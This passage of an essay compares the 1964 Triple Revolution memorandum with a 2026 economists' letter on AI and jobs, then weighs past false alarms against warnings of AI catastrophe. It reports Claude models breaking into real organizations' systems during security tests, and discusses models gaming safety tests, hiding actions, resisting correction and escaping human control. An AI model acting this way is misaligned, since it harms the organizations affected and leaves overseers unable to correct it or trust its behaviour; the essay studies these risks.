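On 13 July 2026, economists and AI researchers released a letter that can be compared with the memorandum. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham as its organizers. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) notes that the text is only four sentences long.

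| | The memorandum, 1964 | The letter, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | 35 people, three of them listed as economists | More than 200 economists and AI researchers at first, including 16 Nobel laureates |
| Hedging | No exact pace, but flat statements that jobs "are disappearing" | AI "may" become radically more powerful and "could" displace many workers |
| Time horizon | Already under way, with radical measures to follow "in the very near future" | Ten years for AI to become more powerful, with no date for job losses |
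| Testable claims | Several, on private jobs, productivity and Black unemployment | None that a lack of job losses could prove wrong |
| Remedies | A guaranteed income, public works, housing and planning agencies | Unspecified "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" |

The signers of the 2026 warning on AI know far more about labour markets than the signers of the 1964 memorandum did, but they also disagree with each other about more. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that the list was approaching 2,000 names within days and ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right. It said so many people agreed because the organizers had kept the text concise and vague.

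Experts' signatures are evidence of a danger only if experts are less likely to sign when the danger is not real. An economist who thought mass displacement quite unlikely could still sign this letter in good conscience, because it says only that displacement could happen, so a signature is weak evidence that the signer expects it. According to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), The Wall Street Journal had surveyed 16 leading economists a month earlier, and half expected AI to make no net difference to the number of jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth.

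The letter is cautious about what will happen but says leaders "must act now". Critics objected to this combination. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution, quoted by Axios, was glad that no policymaker had tried to steer the steam engine. Smith refused to sign because he could not tell which policies he would be endorsing. Andrew McAfee, who wrote the 2011 book *Race Against the Machine* with Brynjolfsson, also declined. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, he called "may" too timid for AI's growing power but doubted that AI would transform the economy by 2030. He would rather have governments build the ability to respond quickly than try to direct the technology before they know its effects.

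The two groups also proposed opposite remedies. The committee wanted more automation and an income for people who no longer needed to work. The letter's signers want leaders to steer AI "in a direction that complements humans", so that people keep working. One signer, the economist Daron Acemoglu, described the industry's pursuit of human-level AI as an agenda for "displacing humans from meaningful work". Much of the 1964 committee would have welcomed that displacement, provided people received an income.

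The letter predicts so little that it avoids the memorandum's most embarrassing failures. But if unemployment is still low in 2036, its signers can say they only called displacement a risk, and readers will have learned little about their judgement. Amodei's forecast of 10% to 20% unemployment is more useful in this respect because people will be able to check it.

### What the job figures can detect

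By mid-2026 AI had not caused a visible fall in total employment. Smith reports that the share of Americans with jobs was about the same as before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, both at ages 20 to 24 and 25 to 54. The employment rate for young college graduates had also barely moved. McAfee adds that advertisements for software jobs had recently risen. These figures are good evidence that mass displacement had not happened by then.

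The most worrying figures concern young workers in occupations whose tasks AI can do. *‘We are driving in the fog’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a dashboard that Brynjolfsson built with the research arm of the payroll company ADP. The dashboard tracks 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations, and it shows employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations shrinking by more than 4% a year.

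Both sets of figures can be right. Suppose a third of workers aged 22 to 25 are in exposed occupations and this age group makes up 8% of all workers. A 4% fall in those jobs would reduce the age group's employment by about 1.3% a year, and total employment by about 0.1%, even if nobody who missed out found other work. Some would, so the effect on the totals could be smaller still. National employment rates can show a large loss of jobs across the economy, but the effect of a loss confined to beginners in exposed occupations would easily be too small to notice.

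The dashboard can detect that kind of loss, but a decline in exposed jobs does not by itself show that AI caused it. Employers may have hired too many programmers a few years earlier, or cut back on beginners because borrowing became expensive. Exposure is also hard to measure. Lichtenberg reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of it. Two use records of what people do with AI systems, while the others rely on expert judgement, ChatGPT's ratings of its own usefulness, or job advertisements. The measures differ most for the jobs that people most often call endangered, such as telemarketing, tax preparation and writing. A finding about "exposed" workers is more convincing if it holds under several of these measures.

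Smith and McAfee cite evidence that companies adopting AI add workers faster than other companies do. This counts against the simplest prediction, that a company will adopt AI and dismiss its staff. But companies that are already growing may be more likely to adopt AI, and those that adopt it may take customers from rivals, who then cut jobs. Employment across the whole industry would be a better test of whether AI reduces jobs.

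These figures cover less than four years since ChatGPT appeared, so they cannot show what more capable systems will do once employers have had time to reorganize work around them. The 1964 committee mistook three years of fast productivity growth for the start of a revolution. It would be a similar mistake to treat four calm years as proof that no revolution is coming.

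## Does its failure count against warnings of an AI catastrophe?

Some sceptics extend the argument about jobs to warnings that AI could kill or disempower humanity. They give these warnings little weight because eminent people have often predicted disasters from new technology that did not come. They rarely cite the memorandum. Writers who name it are nearly always discussing jobs, and the two essays that make the broader argument most bluntly don't mention it.

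### The lists of failed alarms

James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls AI the latest in a series of panics that have all proved wrong. His list in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* includes peak oil, the population bomb and the zombie apocalypse. The entry for 1964 is a *New Republic* article announcing an age of famine, not the Triple Revolution memorandum. Another entry is a pundit's 2019 forecast of a pandemic that would quickly kill tens of millions. Lewis answers that Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years. That is roughly the official count, but the World Health Organization estimated almost 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the forecast was fairly close.

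The economist Jeffrey Miron comes closer to the memorandum in *Will AI Destroy the World?*, which has a sentence on "the 1960s automation panic". Of his five other examples, only one is an alarm, a 1946 warning about nuclear weapons from Einstein's Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists. The other four are predictions that underestimated home computers, the internet (twice) and the iPhone. These four show that experts misjudge technology, but they are no reason to think that experts exaggerate its power. Miron accepts that this time could be different but would bet against it.

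The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, has better examples, because they are predictions of catastrophe by people others took seriously. After the First World War, a British prime minister said that the next war would wipe out European civilization. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people but didn't do that, so the alarm was exaggerated but not baseless.

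None of these lists is a fair sample. In 1974, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy the ozone layer, and governments later agreed to cut their use. A writer collecting failed alarms has no reason to include that warning. To know how often such alarms fail, someone would also have to count the ones that came true and the ones that led people to prevent the harm.

### What carries over from 1964

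Famous signatures are still weak evidence. The American Interest asks how so many serious people could have been so wrong about automation, and part of the answer is that few of the memorandum's signers studied labour markets. *DW11's Shortform* (DW11, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta both signed. These people know AI systems far better than the 1964 committee knew the machines it wrote about. But knowing how to build an AI system is different from knowing how likely it is to overpower people, and someone who thought that very unlikely could still want the tools.

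The committee also mistook three years of fast productivity growth for a permanent change. People who expect humans to lose control of AI soon are usually extrapolating from a few years of very fast progress, which could slow down. Sceptics who expect AI to remain harmless because it has not yet caused a catastrophe are also extrapolating.

Finally, the committee demanded radical measures based on a causal story that nobody had tested. The usual story of an AI catastrophe also has several steps. Developers build systems more capable than people, and some of these systems pursue goals the developers did not intend, a problem researchers call misalignment. The systems then gain the means to act on those goals, and people cannot stop them.

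There is some evidence for the second step. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four times the company's Claude models broke into real organizations' computer systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error made this untrue. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor security, but also to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

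Those incidents fall far short of a system that nobody can stop, but researchers have no reliable way to measure how far. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, calls the science of this risk nascent, "to put it generously". She writes that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the companies' tests.

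### Is there anything like spending to put things right?

The 1964 forecast failed because more spending could create new jobs. Governments already knew how to raise spending, and the machines did not interfere. Sceptics can suggest several remedies that might work similarly if people began to lose control of AI.

Gradual progress could give people warning of an AI catastrophe. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, the economist said that people would see concrete signs of trouble before it was too late, because innovation consists mostly of many small improvements. He gave the example of locomotives, where even the biggest single improvements since about 1800 were a small part of the total gain in the best models. But gradual progress helps only if people recognize the signs and have time to act, and they will have less time if AI speeds up AI research. METR's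 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that catastrophic risk from the AI models of mid-July 2026 was low, but that these models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold.

Competition might help as well, since rival companies' systems could detect and resist one that went wrong, though they may share its faults if their developers trained them in similar ways. Competition also gives companies a reason to hurry. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces a critic's list of complaints about Anthropic, including the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Dario Amodei, its chief executive, conceded that Anthropic could have handled that better.

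Law restrains powerful people and companies mostly by punishing them or making them pay after they have done harm. Neither would help after an extinction, so the law would have to stop dangerous systems in advance. Cotra thinks this will probably require shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally. She also thinks people lack the basic knowledge needed even to discuss such standards, including what each company is doing now and how well it works.

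The most promising candidate is repair after small failures, which is how aviation became safe. Something like this happened in 2026, when Anthropic changed its practices after the break-ins, and both it and OpenAI reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. Anthropic's search for incidents was less reassuring. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins, but missed a fourth from January that came to light only in August. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. People could still respond after seven months because the fourth break-in had done little damage and left them in charge of the records. A system that could hide its actions or prevent people from changing it might not allow a second attempt at repair.

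These mechanisms could still work, especially together, but nobody has shown that they would. A misaligned system might also resist them, whereas the machines of the 1960s could not resist a tax cut. The reason the 1964 forecast failed is therefore weak evidence that warnings about losing control of AI will prove wrong.

### What survivors can learn from surviving

Nobody can look back on the extinction of their own species, which makes a run of false alarms about extinction harder to interpret. Suppose the inhabitants of 1,000 planets each develop ten technologies, and each technology has a 5% chance of killing everyone on the planet. About 599 of the planets survive (1,000 × 0.95¹⁰), and sceptics on all of them can truthfully say that none of the ten warnings came true. Sceptics on another 1,000 planets, where the technologies were harmless, can say the same. If the danger had been mass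 unemployment instead, people on the other 401 planets would have survived to record the warnings that came true.

Philosophers disagree about whether people should count their own survival as evidence. Suppose someone starts out thinking that dangerous and harmless planets are equally likely. If she counts her survival, she will now put the chance that her planet is harmless at about 63% (1,000 / 1,599), the same as she would after ten false alarms about unemployment. If she does not count it, she stays at 50%.

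This makes the record weaker evidence against a warning of extinction, but it doesn't support the warning. It also does little to defend warnings of smaller disasters. Many people would survive a war or an epidemic that killed a tenth of humanity, so their descendants could count how often such disasters happened.

### The committee's warning about nuclear weapons

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution also warned that new weapons could not win wars but could "obliterate civilization". That warning is a better comparison for warnings of an AI catastrophe than the committee's forecast about jobs. The weapons have not obliterated civilization, yet few people call the warning refuted. Even CSIS's Lewis exempts nuclear war from his list of panics and calls nuclear weapons the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe.

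The committee's forecast about jobs was wrong because what it predicted for the coming years did not happen. Its claim about nuclear weapons was about what they could do, so years without a nuclear war do not refute it. Refuting it would take evidence that the weapons were fewer or weaker than the committee believed, or that civilization would survive their use.

Miron misses this distinction when he quotes the Einstein committee as saying nuclear weapons would "surely destroy our civilization" and adds that they have not. The committee said this would happen if war broke out.

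In 1979, as Mueller recalls, the political scientist Hans Morgenthau declared that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a strategic nuclear war. Each year without such a war counts against that forecast, but how much depends on the yearly probability of war. If the chance of nuclear war had been 10% in every year since 1964, the chance of avoiding one for 62 years would have been about 0.15%. At 1% a year, it would have been about 54%. The absence of nuclear war is therefore strong evidence against a yearly chance of 10%, but very little evidence against 1%.

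The committee was wrong when it wrote that weapons had "eliminated war as a method for resolving international conflicts". American combat troops were in Vietnam a year later.

Warnings about AI include both kinds of claim. Miron quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI leads to human extinction within thirty years. This is a forecast, though even if it is right, survival is more likely than extinction. The claim that AI could cause extinction is about possibility, but it is less well supported than the claim about bombs. Nuclear weapons existed in 1964, and two had destroyed cities. Nobody has yet built an AI system that can overpower humanity, so the claim that AI could do so is partly a prediction about what people will build.

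### How much precaution a small chance can justify

People can reasonably guard against something that will probably never happen. A 0.1% chance of killing 8 billion people is equivalent, on average, to 8 million deaths. A precaution is worth taking, by this reasoning, if:

**reduction in probability × harm > cost of the precaution**

But the estimate of the harm can be made as large as anyone likes. If it includes all the people who would otherwise live in the future, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction could justify almost any sacrifice, and so could any other warning of a large enough catastrophe.

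The first term of the formula sets one limit. Anyone who asks for a costly measure should have evidence that it would lower the risk, and should count the harm it would do, including any other dangers it would increase. The 1964 committee did not meet this standard, because it had neither estimated the cost of its guaranteed income nor shown that the ordinary remedy would fail.

Hanson's interview suggests a second limit, which concerns the risk of acting too early. He imagined asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. They would have known too little to do anything useful, so they would have done better to save their resources. He also worried that if many people warned about AI before the problem was acute, the public would learn to dismiss the warnings as fearmongering.

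That argument for waiting was stronger in 2019 than it is now. Hanson said that useful preparation usually starts from concrete designs, and researchers now have concrete systems and failures to study. Cotra wants outside investigators to examine them and publish as much of their evidence as possible. This would demand much less than a long halt to AI development, and it would help people decide whether a halt was justified.

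### Which past cases should count?

Hanson based his doubts on the outside view, telling AI Impacts that the current boom resembled those of the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s. He agreed that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, was a large step, but thought it no larger than others in seventy years of computing. He put human-level AI at least a century away. If it were equally likely to arrive in any year, an average wait of 200 years would mean a 0.5% chance each year. He granted that this might be high enough to justify acting immediately. But he thought that if progress was gradual and people were only about halfway to human-level AI, it was much less likely to arrive in the next five years than that rate implied.

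Hanson had been arguing with Eliezer Yudkowsky for more than a decade. In Hanson's account, Yudkowsky thought that AI might appear so suddenly, and in such a concentrated place, that people could influence it only beforehand. Yudkowsky also objected to the outside view in a 2010 essay on LessWrong. He thought it worked well for cases that closely resemble earlier ones, such as predicting how long a student will take to finish a thesis. With something new, he argued, each side can choose the reference class that gives the answer it wants, then refuse to discuss the details.

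Yudkowsky was right that the choice of comparison matters. Lewis puts AI among failed panics, and Hanson put it among earlier AI booms. In a 2023 statement, hundreds of researchers and executives put it beside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone else could compare it with the arrival of humans, which went badly for many other large animals. But people can also use Yudkowsky's objection as an excuse to ignore any record they don't like, and a detailed story about causes is what misled the committee in 1964.

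One way to settle the question is to check each side's predictions. Hanson said that people with long experience in the field could best judge how close AI was, and that he would be very surprised if anyone with broad experience thought the field was almost there. Seven years later, the chief scientists of two major AI companies were asking for tools to pace automated AI development. Progress has been much faster than Hanson expected, which counts heavily against his timetable but does not show that AI will escape control.

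### Evidence about AI itself

Direct evidence about current systems should count for more than any of these comparisons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company had failed to detect. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company still raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

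In October, three METR researchers examined that part of the case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

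The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. Their judgement is still better evidence that the AI of mid-2026 was not about to cause a catastrophe than any list of false alarms. It is much less reassuring about later models, because Anthropic and its rivals are working to remove the limits on capability that kept the risk low.
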